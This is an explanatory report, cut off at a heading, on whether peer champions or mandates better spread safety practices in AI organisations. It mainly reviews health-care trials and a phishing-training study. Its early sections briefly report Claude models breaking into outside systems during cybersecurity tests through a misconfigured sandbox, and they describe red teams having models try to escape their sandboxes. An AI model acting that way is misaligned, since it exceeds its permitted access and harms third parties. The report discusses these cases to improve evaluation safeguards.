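# Peer champions and top-down mandates as ways to spread safety practice inside AI organisations

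## What are peer champions and mandates, and which AI safety practices are they meant to spread?

A peer champion is a colleague who promotes a practice through advice, example and persistence. A mandate is a requirement imposed by management or the law, with or without enforcement. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence can use either to spread safety practices among their staff, often as part of what many of them call responsible AI, their internal work on the harms and ethics of AI. Most of the careful research on choosing between the two comes from health care, where researchers have tried both with doctors and nurses. No published trial seems to compare them inside an AI company.

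A company might want every team to check that a sandbox, or test environment, has no route to the internet before anyone tests an AI model in it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes this check in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it asks outside testers to verify the set-up before every evaluation. It made the request after incidents in which Claude models broke into other people's systems during tests.

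A champion would try to spread the check among nearby colleagues, who don't have to copy her. She might run it where they can see it, share the script that does it in two minutes, sit with a newcomer the first time, and describe the open connection she once found in a sandbox that everybody had assumed was safe. A mandate would come from management and apply to the whole company. Management could write the check into policy, require everyone to take a half-hour course, or change the launch software so that no model loads until the check has passed. The software change leaves an engineer almost no choice, while a line in a policy document may change nothing.

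### Opinion leaders and appointed champions

The word "champion" covers two kinds of people. Opinion leaders are people their colleagues already trust and consult, and researchers usually identify them by asking those colleagues. Appointed champions volunteer or are named by management to promote a practice, whether or not anyone already goes to them for advice.

Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) distinguish opinion leaders from champions in *Local opinion leaders*, a review of randomised trials in health care. They say an opinion leader earns influence through technical competence, approachability and conformity to the group's norms, and that rank matters little. Champions get their role from management, and it is unclear whether they influence colleagues through respect or through management's backing.

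The method of selection therefore matters. In the sociometric method, which most trials in that review used, members of a group fill in a questionnaire about which of their colleagues are influential. *Opinion leaders and changes over time* recounts that the usual questionnaire grew out of interviews with family doctors in Michigan, which found that opinion leaders enjoy sharing what they know, keep up to date in their field, and treat others as equals. An AI company could ask each engineer whom they would consult about a test set-up, then recruit the people named most often. This would produce a different list from a sign-up form in the staff newsletter.

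Researchers have not consistently distinguished "champion" from "opinion leader". Miech, Rattray and colleagues (2018), in *Inside help*, read 199 articles on champions in health care and found several that applied both terms to the same person, sometimes in one sentence. They define a champion as someone who works inside the organisation, cares about the change for its own sake, pushes it relentlessly even without recognition or pay, has energy and charm, and holds strong convictions. This is an ideal that a half-hearted nominee would not meet, though most companies would still list the nominee in their champions programme. Santos, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care*, come closer to ordinary usage by defining champions as people who volunteer or are appointed to promote an innovation enthusiastically.

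Good results for opinion leaders do not necessarily carry over to volunteer champions at an AI company. Flodgren and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that opinion leaders lose influence when workshops or mail-outs formalise their role, so a company might weaken its most trusted engineer's influence by giving them a title and a slide deck. They add that colleagues' choices of opinion leader change over time and may differ by topic, which would mean repeating the survey.

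### Three things called mandates

Mandatory training requires staff to complete a course, but not to apply what it teaches. An engineer can pass a course on sandboxes and then skip the sandbox check without breaking the training rule.

An enforced procedure is a step that must be completed before work can continue, such as a review before release. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for about a month, then required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could be used in another training run. Enforcement still depends on the people who carry it out, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

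A legal duty falls on the organisation as a whole. A law might, for instance, require a company to report serious incidents to a regulator within a fixed number of days. The company then has to turn that duty into something its staff do, through a course, a procedure, a champion or a memo, because the engineer who first notices the problem may never have heard of the law.

Audit and feedback, which means measuring what staff do and showing them the results, can be part of either approach. Management can require it, and a champion can bring the results to a team meeting.

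### The practices at stake

Evaluation discipline is the habit of planning, isolating, checking and recording tests of AI systems, so that people can trust the results and the tests do no harm. Good practice includes confirming that the sandbox has no internet connection and telling the model which targets are in scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an example of bad practice. The company told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew.

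Incident reporting means telling the organisation about events that caused harm and about near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. If an engineer finds an open connection before a test and closes it without telling anyone, that test is protected but every other team remains exposed. When Anthropic found incidents of its own, it stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the first signs appeared, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations four days later, and published an account three days after that. It describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigations look for what went wrong rather than for someone to blame.

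Red teaming is deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses before others do. On the day before launch, a poor red team works through a list of requests it knows the model refuses and records a pass. Anthropic asks more of its testing partners. Before the real tests begin, they should have the model try to break out of its own sandbox, with no internet connection, under close human supervision, and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

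These practices differ in how easily an outsider can tell whether they are done well. Software can record whether a connection was open, but it cannot easily record a near miss that an engineer kept quiet about or an attack that a red team never thought of.

Staff also differ between developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use systems usually built by someone else. At a developer, evaluation discipline might apply to a model that can attack computer networks. At a hospital that has bought a letter-writing assistant, it might mean testing the assistant on made-up patients before using it for real ones. Deployers tend to have fewer specialists, and many of the people whose habits matter are non-champions, staff with no formal safety role and no prior wish to lead on safety. Developers have a different problem, which is that some of the relevant work happens outside their organisation.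 The open connection was in Irregular's environment, where Anthropic's champions and policies had no direct influence, so Anthropic had to ask its partners to commit to the new practices.

### Why each approach might work, and how it might fail

The theoretical case for champions goes back to the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) describes how new ideas spread through a group. A few people adopt an idea early, others watch them, and once enough people have adopted it, adoption sustains itself. Opinion leaders can bring a practice to that point because many people in the group talk to them.

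Morena, Gaias and Larkin (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Clinical Champions*, describe two stages at which a champion can help clinicians change. Clinicians who do not yet intend to change need to believe that the practice is worthwhile and that people they respect do it, and a champion shows them both by example. Clinicians who do intend to change tend to get stuck on practical matters, and a champion helps them by teaching the skill and mentoring. Both stages depend on the champion being credible and present every day, since someone who works on the ward knows where the new routine will cause problems. They present these pathways as proposals that still need testing.

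The argument for mandates is that a rule covers everybody, including people who would never attend a champion's talk. It also has authority that an engineer can invoke when a manager wants to launch immediately. And it can outlast the people who argued for it, since a check built into the launch software remains after they leave the company.

Psychologists have long warned that rules can provoke reactance. *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, a review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, describes this as an unpleasant arousal that people feel when something threatens a freedom they believed they had, and that drives them to win the freedom back. Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. The review cites Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), who found that people tended to rationalise a restriction that was certain to take effect and to resist one that might not. If that holds in AI companies,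 a launch check that nobody can skip should provoke less resistance than a policy that managers waive whenever a deadline is near.

Experiments on vaccination show that mandates can provoke resentment. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) asked 993 people in Germany to imagine either a voluntary or a compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Reactance, or resentment at losing a choice, averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 7 under compulsion and 2.54 under free choice. Explaining why high vaccination rates mattered reduced the reaction to compulsion. Among people who disliked mandates, the resentment also reduced their willingness to have a flu vaccination that remained voluntary.

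In *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result from the United States. In the last of their four studies, 606 adults imagined that their employer either required a vaccination or left it up to them. Intention to vaccinate averaged 3.59 on a five-point scale under the requirement and 3.36 under free choice, and people prone to reactance responded to the requirement much as others did.

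The two results are compatible, because people can resent a rule and obey it. Both teams measured feelings and intentions in imagined situations, so neither result shows what people would actually do. Still, they suggest that engineers at an AI company will probably run a compulsory isolation check, and that the greater risk is that they will skip related voluntary steps, such as mentioning a near miss.

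Each approach also has an expected failure, which is still a hypothesis to test. Champions may mainly reach engineers who would have checked the sandbox anyway, so a lively programme could leave other engineers' habits unchanged. Mandates may lead staff to enter "isolation verified" on a form without opening the network settings. A company can test for either problem by comparing what people say or sign with the computer logs.

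### Measuring whether a practice has spread

People who say a programme "worked" can be referring to very different achievements. These can be ordered as steps, illustrated here with invented figures for a company of 200 engineers.

| Rung | What it means | Isolation check |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a course | Staff attended or clicked through | 196 of 200 finish the module |
| Knowing | Staff can say what to do and why | 150 of 200 answer correctly a month later |
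| Doing | Staff follow the practice at work | Engineers run the check before 110 of 200 tests |
| Fewer harms | Less goes wrong | Fewer tests reach outside systems |

The third rung is adherence, the share of occasions on which staff follow the recommended practice, here 55%. Santos and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowledge or attitude, actual use, and outcomes. Flodgren and colleagues excluded studies that measured only knowledge or performance in a test situation.

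The top rung matters most and is the hardest to measure, because harms are rare. Anthropic at first found six harmful runs among 141,006, and later reported a further incident in transcripts that its search had missed. A team that never checks its sandboxes could go years without an accident, so a clean record is weak evidence of good habits.

To compare two groups on the third rung, researchers often report a risk difference, the gap between the groups' rates in percentage points. If teams with a champion run the check before 60 of every 100 tests and teams without one before 50, the risk difference is 10 points. If the champion teams already led by 45 to 40 before the programme began, subtracting that 5-point lead gives an adjusted risk difference of 5 points.

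A review of many trials can summarise their risk differences with a median and an interquartile range. If seven trials give differences of −2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 and 30 points, the median, or middle value, is 8. The interquartile range is 3 to 15, which covers roughly the middle half of the results, so the 30-point result does not distort it. For opinion leaders, Flodgren and colleagues report a median of 10.8 points with an interquartile range of 3.5 to 14.6. That range shows how much results varied between comparisons, not the margin of error around the median.

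Colleagues talk to each other, which complicates most of these studies. When a champion helps one engineer, others nearby will overhear, so randomly assigning individuals would blur the comparison. A cluster randomised trial instead randomly assigns whole hospitals, wards or teams. Miech and colleagues describe a Canadian hospital experiment that randomly assigned 46 work units, half to have a champion for flu vaccination and half to have none.

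Comparing whole teams gives less precise results than comparing the same number of unrelated people, because teammates resemble one another and each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the size of each team and ρ measures how alike teammates are, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical. With ten teams of 20 engineers and ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 200 engineers then provide about as much information as 103 independent people would, and with only five teams on each side, a single unusual team could change the result.

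## Do opinion leaders and appointed champions change what professionals do?

In health care, opinion leaders usually improve their colleagues' practice modestly. In randomised trials, doctors and nurses with an opinion leader typically took the correct action on about eleven more occasions per hundred than similar doctors and nurses without one. Appointed champions may do as well, but researchers have tested them less often and with weaker methods. Much of the evidence in their favour compares hospitals that happened to have a champion with hospitals that did not.

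### How trials find opinion leaders and what the leaders do

In 15 of the 24 opinion leader trials that Flodgren and colleagues reviewed, researchers identified the leaders with the sociometric method, a questionnaire that asks staff which colleagues are influential. They then invited the people with the most nominations to take part.

Seven trials used something closer to the informant method, in which researchers ask a few well-placed people who the influential colleagues are. In an American trial on back pain, the medical managers of two small health organisations named clinicians they knew others respected. The remaining two trials mixed methods. Researchers could also watch who goes to whom for advice, or ask people to rate their own influence. These methods pick out different people, and nobody knows which list works best. The median gain was 10 percentage points in trials that used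 the sociometric method and 11 in those that used informants. The trials differed in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence, but it gives a company no strong reason to insist on the longer sociometric survey.

The survey also misses many staff. Where researchers reported response rates, they ranged from 30% to 67%. If 40 of 100 engineers reply, the people they choose may have influence only among those 40, and the engineers who ignore surveys may be the ones a safety programme most needs to reach.

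Accounts of how opinion leaders are recruited and prepared are patchy. In a Canadian trial on rectal cancer surgery, surgeons at each hospital chose their own leader during a workshop. The leader then encouraged colleagues to invite an outside expert into the operating theatre to demonstrate the surgical technique. In a British trial on how long patients go without fluids before an operation, a contact at each hospital nominated leaders using five questions, including whether different professions would all accept knowledge from the person. The researchers trained the nominees to use a web-based guide, which the nominees then promoted on their wards.

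In a more intensive American diabetes trial, one respected doctor watched each colleague treat three simulated patients on a computer, then spent an hour going through the results with a checklist, praising good decisions and pointing out poor ones. In other trials, leaders ran tutorials, spoke at hospital meetings or taught people one at a time. Programmes lasted from a week to 18 months, with a median of seven months. For 16 of the 24 trials, Flodgren and colleagues could find no description of how often the leaders dealt with the colleagues they were supposed to influence.

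### How large the effect is

Eighteen of the 24 trials had data for the main comparison, which compares any programme that has an opinion leader with a programme that lacks one or with no programme. They covered 249 hospitals, 284 primary care practices and at least 2,216 professionals, mostly doctors in North America. The median follow-up was 12 months. The 10.8-point median gain (interquartile range 3.5 to 14.6) comes from these trials.

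The trials covered topics as varied as urinary catheters, drugs for heart failure and pain relief for children, so Flodgren and colleagues could not average them in the usual way. To get the median, they took the middle result among each trial's main outcomes, and then the middle of those results. A trial on six wards therefore counts as much as one with 252 practices. A trial with 14 outcomes contributes a single number, even if some of the 14 got worse.

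At the invented AI company from the previous section, engineers ran the isolation check before 110 of every 200 tests, or 55%. If opinion leaders worked as well there as in the median health-care trial, which is a large assumption, they would raise that rate by 10.8 percentage points, to about 66%. Teams with leaders would then run the check before about 132 of every 200 tests, compared with 110 for similar teams without leaders. That is one extra check for about every nine tests. Teams with leaders would run 117 checks per 200 tests if the gain were at the lower end of the interquartile range, and 139 if it were at the upper end.

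Whether this is a good result depends on the practice. A hospital that gives the right drug to 11 more patients in every hundred has helped those patients, even if others still don't get it. An isolation check is meant to catch the rare test with an open connection, and 68 of the 200 tests would still go ahead without the check, any of which could have an open connection.

Two further comparisons tested opinion leaders against no programme. In the one where leaders worked alone, the median gain was 9.15 points across five trials (interquartile range −0.3 to 15), so in at least one trial the leaders' colleagues did no better than the comparison group. Three of the five trials share a first author, J. K. Stross, and date from the early 1980s. Flodgren and colleagues rated all three at high risk of bias, partly because the analysis did not account for patients clustering under the same doctors.

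Opinion leaders combined with other measures, such as reminders or performance feedback, produced a median gain of 10.25 points over no intervention across ten trials (interquartile range 0.6 to 15.75). These trials don't show how much of the gain came from the leaders. The median gain was lower, at 7.1 points, in trials where both groups received the same other measures and only one group had a leader.

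Flodgren and colleagues rate the evidence for all these gains as moderate certainty, meaning that further research may well change the estimate. Thirteen of the 24 trials had a moderate or high risk of bias, but their median effect (11.0 points) was similar to that of the 11 trials at low risk (11.5 points).

A more awkward problem for a company is that few of those eligible took part in some trials. Only 8% of eligible doctors agreed to join an American trial on asthma care, and 19 of 188 eligible hospitals joined the British fasting trial. Volunteers are probably easier to persuade than people who decline, and a company-wide programme has to include both.

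### Heart-attack care in Minnesota

One of the better trials took place in the 1990s, when doctors knew that certain cheap drugs saved lives after a heart attack but often failed to give them. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) randomly assigned 20 community hospitals in Minnesota to have opinion leaders and 17 to serve as controls. They wanted doctors to give more aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs (thrombolytics) to eligible elderly patients, and more beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart, to all eligible patients. They also wanted them to stop giving lidocaine as a routine precaution, since it can prevent a dangerous heart rhythm but can also kill.

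The researchers used a validated survey to identify the leaders. The leaders then talked with colleagues in small and large groups, gave informal advice, and helped to rewrite their hospitals' treatment protocols. They focused on the evidence for each drug, how their hospital's performance compared with others', and what was stopping people from changing. Control hospitals received figures on their own performance by post, which made the trial a tougher test of opinion leaders than a comparison with no intervention.

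The researchers studied 2,409 patients from the ten months before the programme and 2,938 from a later ten-month period, and calculated how much each hospital had changed.

| Treatment | Hospitals with opinion leaders | Control hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, elderly patients | up 13 points, from 77% | down 3 points |
| Beta-blockers | up 31 points, from 49% | up 18 points |
| Thrombolytics, elderly patients | no gain from the programme, from 73% | |
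| Routine lidocaine (less is better) | down by about half | down by about half |

Hospitals with opinion leaders had a 16-point advantage on aspirin and a 13-point advantage on beta-blockers. Descriptions of the trial can make the effect sound larger. *Opinion leaders positively influence AMI therapy* (1998), a trade press report, gives the beta-blocker gain as 63%, because the rate rose 31 points from a starting rate of 49%. The controls also improved, by 30% relative to their own starting rate.

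The lidocaine result shows why a programme needs a control group. The share of patients who received lidocaine when they should not have fell to about 10% in both groups. If Soumerai and colleagues had studied only the 20 hospitals with leaders, they could easily have credited the leaders with halving a dangerous practice. They suggest instead that general changes in medical knowledge and hospital protocols had made it obsolete. A company that appoints champions in the same month as a widely reported accident would also find it hard to tell how much of any change in its figures was due to the champions.

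Encouragement from colleagues may have failed with thrombolytics because doctors had reasons to hesitate. The drugs work, but they can cause serious bleeding, and nearly two thirds of the eligible patients who did not receive them were over 85, had other severe illnesses, or had reached hospital six hours or more after the attack. Deciding whether to give aspirin required much less judgement.

Soumerai and colleagues concluded from this that opinion leaders can speed up the adoption of good practice when national guidelines and rigorous evidence have already defined it. At an AI company, the isolation check probably comes close to meeting that condition, because everyone can agree on what a closed connection looks like. The decision about when a red team has tried hard enough does not meet it, and respected colleagues might promote conflicting answers.

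### Where opinion leaders made little difference

Some of the clearest failures come from trials in which the leader had to do very little. *A randomized trial to assess the impact of opinion leader endorsed evidence* (McAlister, Fradette and colleagues, 2006) describes a plan to send family doctors a one-page treatment guideline for individual heart patients, endorsed by local opinion leaders. The trial involved 480 patients and at least 252 doctors in Edmonton and Calgary, Canada. Each doctor in the opinion-leader group received one fax. Flodgren and colleagues report that six months later, these doctors were no more likely to have started patients on a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or increased the dose.

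The trial was designed to detect a gain of 15 points, so it could have missed a gain of the usual size. However, a similar Canadian trial with faxed summaries also found no effect. A third, on bone-strengthening drugs after a wrist fracture, did find one, but it also included phone calls from nurses to patients and reminders to doctors. A signature alone does not seem to carry much of a person's influence. At a company, the equivalent would be an all-staff email about sandbox checks, sent under the name of a famous engineer who does not mention them again.

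Flodgren and colleagues also considered why some results were unfavourable. When a programme had many targets, leaders may have pushed the ones they cared about and neglected others. In a trial on colon cancer, an expert gave the same lecture to both groups before the local leaders began, and practice improved so much in both that the leaders could add little. Leaders may also have been unsure how to bring about change, or the survey may have identified the wrong people. In a trial that encouraged nurses to help women give birth without an epidural, the outcome also depended on the women, many of whom may have wanted one.

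These explanations are guesses made after the results were known, but they suggest that a leader has the best chance of changing what colleagues do by focusing on one clear target that those colleagues control and often miss.

### Patients, costs and the missing descriptions

The trials provide little evidence that better adherence led to fewer harms. Three of the 24 counted yes-or-no outcomes for patients, and Flodgren and colleagues rate that evidence as of very low certainty. The best result came from maternity hospitals in Argentina and Uruguay, where Althabe and colleagues (2008) set up teams of three to six birth attendants to give more women a drug that prevents bleeding and to make fewer surgical cuts. Blood losses of more than half a litre fell by 45% relative to the control hospitals, with a margin of error from 9% to 71%. The programme lasted 18 months, the longest of any in the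 review, and combined the teams with other measures.

The other two trials found little difference between groups. In the Canadian rectal cancer trial, hospitals received workshops, opinion leaders, expert demonstrations, questionnaires and feedback. Local recurrence differed by 0.1 points, and the rate of permanent colostomy by 1.4 points. A trial on breastfeeding found similar rates in both groups. Of five further trials that measured patients on a scale, only one found an improvement. In that trial, parents of children with asthma reported one fewer emergency visit every four years.

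No trial reported what the programme cost, but payments to doctors in the diabetes trial give some indication. Researchers paid $100 to those who only filled in surveys, $200 to those who worked through the simulated patients, and $600 to those who also had the session with the opinion leader. These payments leave out the leader's hours, which might be the scarcest resource at an AI company because the engineers everybody consults tend to be busy as a result.

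Most trial reports left out what the opinion leaders did, and this gap matters at least as much as the missing costs. Because of it, Flodgren and colleagues couldn't determine whether informal teaching works better than lectures, frequent contact better than occasional contact, or teams of leaders better than a single leader. A company that wants to copy the 10.8-point result knows roughly how to choose the leaders, but much less about what to ask them to do.

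### The evidence on appointed champions

Companies more often have champions than opinion leaders, but champions have been studied differently. Santos and colleagues searched for every quantitative study that tried to measure what champions achieve in health care, and found 35 after screening 7,566 records. In 23 of these, researchers surveyed or audited clinics or hospitals at a single point in time and checked whether those with a champion did better. Most of the 35 identified champions with a single question, typically whether the respondent's workplace had one. Only four described champions being appointed for the purpose.

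In a cluster randomised trial included in the review, Bentz and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 19 American clinics to receive or not receive electronic feedback on how often staff referred smokers to a telephone helpline. They identified which clinics had a champion by interviewing managers and lead nurses. Clinics with a champion had more than three times the odds of connecting a patient to the helpline, but champions were not randomly assigned, so those clinics may also have been keener on referring smokers.

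Santos and colleagues sorted the results by who was supposed to change.

| Who was supposed to change | Studies | Champions linked to improvement | Mixed results | No link | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations adopting a programme or technology | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staff using a practice or technology | 17 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff knowledge and attitudes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
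| Patients' health or experience | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

They conclude that champions are associated with more adoption by organisations, and that the evidence for staff and patients is mixed. The adoption finding is less useful for safety practice than it may seem, because an organisation can adopt a reporting system while its staff go on ignoring it. The row on staff is more relevant to an engineer about to launch a test, and fewer than half the studies in that row found a clear link.

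#### Why counting studies can mislead

Santos and colleagues used vote counting because the studies differed too much to average. Each study got one vote, based on whether its results were statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. They judged champions effective if at least 60% of the votes in a group of four or more studies were positive, and ineffective if at least 60% showed no significant link or a negative one. They classed anything else as mixed.

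The method ignores the size of an effect and how precisely researchers measured it, as Santos and colleagues acknowledge. One study in their review, Ellerbeck and colleagues (2006), compared hospitals with and without a physician champion, among 44 in the United States, on four measures of heart-attack care. The odds that a patient received the right drug were higher with a champion on all four, by 17%, 31%, 45% and, for beta-blockers when patients went home, more than 300%. Only the last increase was statistically significant. Under the method's rules, a study with three non-significant results out of four counts as showing no effect, even though all four estimates here favoured champions.

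Small studies make this worse. Suppose champions work, and ten researchers each run a study with a 40% chance of detecting the effect. On average, four will find a significant effect and six will not, so a reviewer following the rule would conclude that champions don't work. More studies of the same size would make this wrong conclusion look better supported.

A single study can also change the verdict. Five positive results out of seven is 71%, which passes the threshold for organisations. If one of the five had not been positive, the share would have been 57%, and the review's headline finding would have been "mixed".

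A study counted as positive can also contain an odd result. One of the studies counted as showing that champions save lives, by Bradley and colleagues (2012), surveyed 533 American hospitals about heart attacks. According to a synopsis by the Commonwealth Fund, having both physician and nurse champions was one of several strategies associated with lower death rates, along with having a cardiologist always on site and holding monthly meetings with the ambulance service. But in the figures that Santos and colleagues extracted, hospitals with only a nurse champion had the highest death rate. The rate was 0.88 points lower in hospitals with both kinds of champion and 0.70 points lower in hospitals with no champion. Hospitals that left heart care to an enthusiastic nurse probably differed in other ways from hospitals where senior doctors took charge. A survey can't separate the effects of those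 differences from the effect of the champion, so these figures don't show that nurse champions endanger patients.

The one study that linked champions to worse practice may have a similar explanation. American cystic fibrosis centres with a designated champion had about half the odds of applying a guideline on helping patients' parents to stop smoking. Perhaps centres appointed champions because they were struggling with the guideline.

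#### Studies in which researchers introduced or removed champions

The more informative studies are those in which someone deliberately introduced or removed champions. In the Canadian flu experiment, vaccination rates in units with champions rose from 44% to 54% in a year. They were 11 points higher than in units without champions, which is close to the median gain for opinion leaders. Flu vaccination is also voluntary and protects other people, so it is closer to reporting a near miss than most medical practices are.

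Champions may influence only people who do the same job as they do. At an American hospital, Campbell (2008) appointed six intensive care nurses to champion a programme to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with two nurses on each shift for four weeks. Nurses became much more likely to screen patients as the protocol required, but doctors, who had to start the treatment, did not change detectably. This was a before-and-after study at one hospital, so it cannot prove that the champions influenced only other nurses. Damschroder and colleagues, cited by Santos and colleagues, suggest that one champion may be enough to bring in a new technology, but that changing what people do may take a group from several professions. An AI company that draws all its champions from the security team might find that they persuade only security engineers.

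From January 2010 to July 2011, two champions at a neonatal unit in India promoted skin-to-skin contact between mothers and newborns by training nurses and showing videos to mothers. Soni and colleagues (2016) compared that period with the time after the champions had left. Mothers started skin-to-skin contact at a lower rate after the champions left, and those who did it spent about an hour and a half less on it per day. Breastfeeding, which the programme also encouraged, did not decline significantly. The decline in skin-to-skin contact within about two years is a reason to doubt that an enthusiastic volunteer can sustain a safety routine alone.

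#### Care homes

Hall, Flodgren and colleagues (2021), in *Champions for improved adherence to guidelines in long-term care homes*, included only randomised trials and found 12, from Europe, Australia and North America. In each, a member of the nursing staff took responsibility for one topic, such as mouth care or preventing infections. They excluded influential outside experts, so the review covers champions but not opinion leaders.

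Only three of the 12 trials, with 260 staff in total, measured what staff did. Gains over homes or staff without a programme ranged from 4 points for preventing pressure sores in residents who were in bed to 45 points for preventing them in residents who were sitting in a chair, both in the same trial. The programmes always combined the champion with training, and usually also with measures such as posters, feedback or screening tools, so the trials can't show how much the champion contributed.

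One exception is an Australian trial by McCabe and colleagues (2013) on recognising depression, which compared staff who received training with staff who received the same training plus a champion. Staff with a champion did better by 23 points, but the comparison included only 69 staff and the margin of error ran from 5 to 52 points, so the true effect could be barely worth the trouble or among the largest in the field. Hall and colleagues rate this evidence as very uncertain and consider it premature to recommend champions widely in care homes.

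All 12 trials were rated at high risk of bias, and four of the 11 cluster trials did not account for clustering in their analysis. Residents had slightly cleaner teeth and dentures in the homes with champions, but most other measures of their health, including infections, showed no clear difference.

Other reviewers have been more optimistic. Miech and colleagues found that champions generally helped new practices take hold, and four of the studies behind that finding had assigned champions at random. Hall and colleagues point out that all four favoured the champion, but one was McCabe's trial and another seems to have been the flu experiment. The reviews keep drawing on the same few studies, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

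### Why the evidence is weaker for appointed champions

Part of the explanation is that the reviewers accepted different kinds of evidence. Flodgren and colleagues accepted only randomised trials with objective measures of what professionals did, while Santos and colleagues accepted any quantitative design, including surveys in which staff rated their own enthusiasm. Comparing the two reviews therefore means comparing strong studies of opinion leaders with weak studies of champions, and weak studies can make a method look worse than it is as easily as better. In the two experiments that isolate a champion, the gains of 11 and 23 points are no smaller than those for opinion leaders. These results make more experiments worth running, but two are too few to give much reason to expect a gain of 23 points.

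Champions and opinion leaders may also be different kinds of people. Hall and colleagues describe champions as equals of their co-workers, without the higher standing that opinion leaders tend to have. But the trials don't clearly separate the two. The diabetes trial counts as a trial of an opinion leader, yet the leader was also the medical director of the organisation's diabetes project, and colleagues knew this doctor as a diabetes champion. None of the 12 care-home trials reported how the champions were chosen, so some of them may have been people a survey would have identified as opinion leaders. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some teams to a leader they chose and others to a volunteer, which would settle the matter.

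Vague roles look like a weaker explanation, because the trials of opinion leaders are nearly as vague about roles. Preparation, however, is a particular problem for champions. Only two of the care-home trials reported the amount of training, which ranged from two and a half to 15 hours. Reports from other parts of health care are also thin. Among 15 cluster randomised trials with local change champions, 12 gave the champions specific training and 11 offered some support afterwards, but only two taught them anything about how people or organisations change their behaviour. Most champions apparently learned the new practice but had to work out for themselves how to persuade others to adopt it.

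Weak study designs therefore explain most of the gap in the evidence, and it is still unclear who makes a better messenger. A company that already has volunteers can keep them. It could run the survey to see how many of them are named, then fill any gaps with other people from the list.

Hall and colleagues also examined which problems champions can solve by matching their usual activities, such as teaching, encouraging and showing what happens when a practice is neglected, against a standard list of what drives behaviour. Champions seemed best suited to staff who lack knowledge, confidence or support from colleagues, or who don't believe that the practice matters. They seemed less suited to problems of memory and attention. For example, a trusted colleague might persuade an engineer who thinks the isolation check is pointless, but an engineer who already agrees with the check and forgets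 it in the evening with a test to launch probably needs something else.

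## Does mandatory training change behaviour?

Mandatory training seems to change behaviour only slightly. Most of the evidence concerns phishing emails, which trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Companies test their staff with fake phishing emails, so researchers can compare how often trained and untrained people click. In the largest trials, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate. Educational meetings for doctors and nurses have done somewhat better, with a typical gain of about four percentage points.

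### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial published in 2025, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, through eight months of fake phishing emails in 2023. The employees included doctors, nurses, accountants and IT staff.

Everyone had to take an online security course once a year. Anyone who clicked the link in a fake email also got embedded training, a web page they hadn't asked to see but could close at once.

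Only the embedded training was randomised. The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people for the whole trial. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page whenever they clicked. The page was either reading material or a question-and-answer exercise, and its advice was either general or specific to the email the person had just fallen for. The control group saw an error message that did not mention phishing.

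The medical centre also randomly split each group into four, which received the ten emails in different orders, because some emails were far more convincing than others. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall by 29 percentage points even if it had trained nobody. Ho and colleagues could instead compare trained and untrained people who had received the same email.

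On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (margin of error 5% to 14%), so the gain is probably not due to chance, but it is small. At the invented AI company where engineers run the isolation check before 110 of every 200 tests, a 1.7-point gain would add three or four checks per 200 tests, while the median gain for opinion leaders would add about 22.

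The benefit also varied from email to email. For an email about a problem with a login account, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1% of the trained groups. For one about the vacation policy, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups. None of the four pages was consistently the best.

Embedded training also reaches few people at a time, because only those who click see it. In a typical round, about one employee in ten clicked. By the end of the trial, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth.

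### How staff used the training pages

Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the page, between 37% and 51% were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though some of those zeros may come from browsers that blocked the timer. People reached the end and pressed the button to confirm they had finished in only 24% of sessions. Boredom with repeated training does not seem to be the reason, since people finished 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones.

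People who had finished at least one question-and-answer session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had seen one without finishing it. This is a correlation, because staff chose whether to finish, and those who did may simply be more careful people.

Ho and colleagues offer a partial reply. If finishers did better only because they were more careful, those who finished the plain reading pages should have done better too, and they did not. But finishing a reading page took only a scroll and a click, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question, so the exercise may have picked out more conscientious people. The trial cannot settle this, because it did not randomly assign who finished.

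However, each additional reading page that someone finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking a phishing link later. Only people who click repeatedly can finish several pages, so the correlation may partly reflect who was already prone to clicking, even though Ho and colleagues adjusted for past mistakes.

### The compulsory annual course

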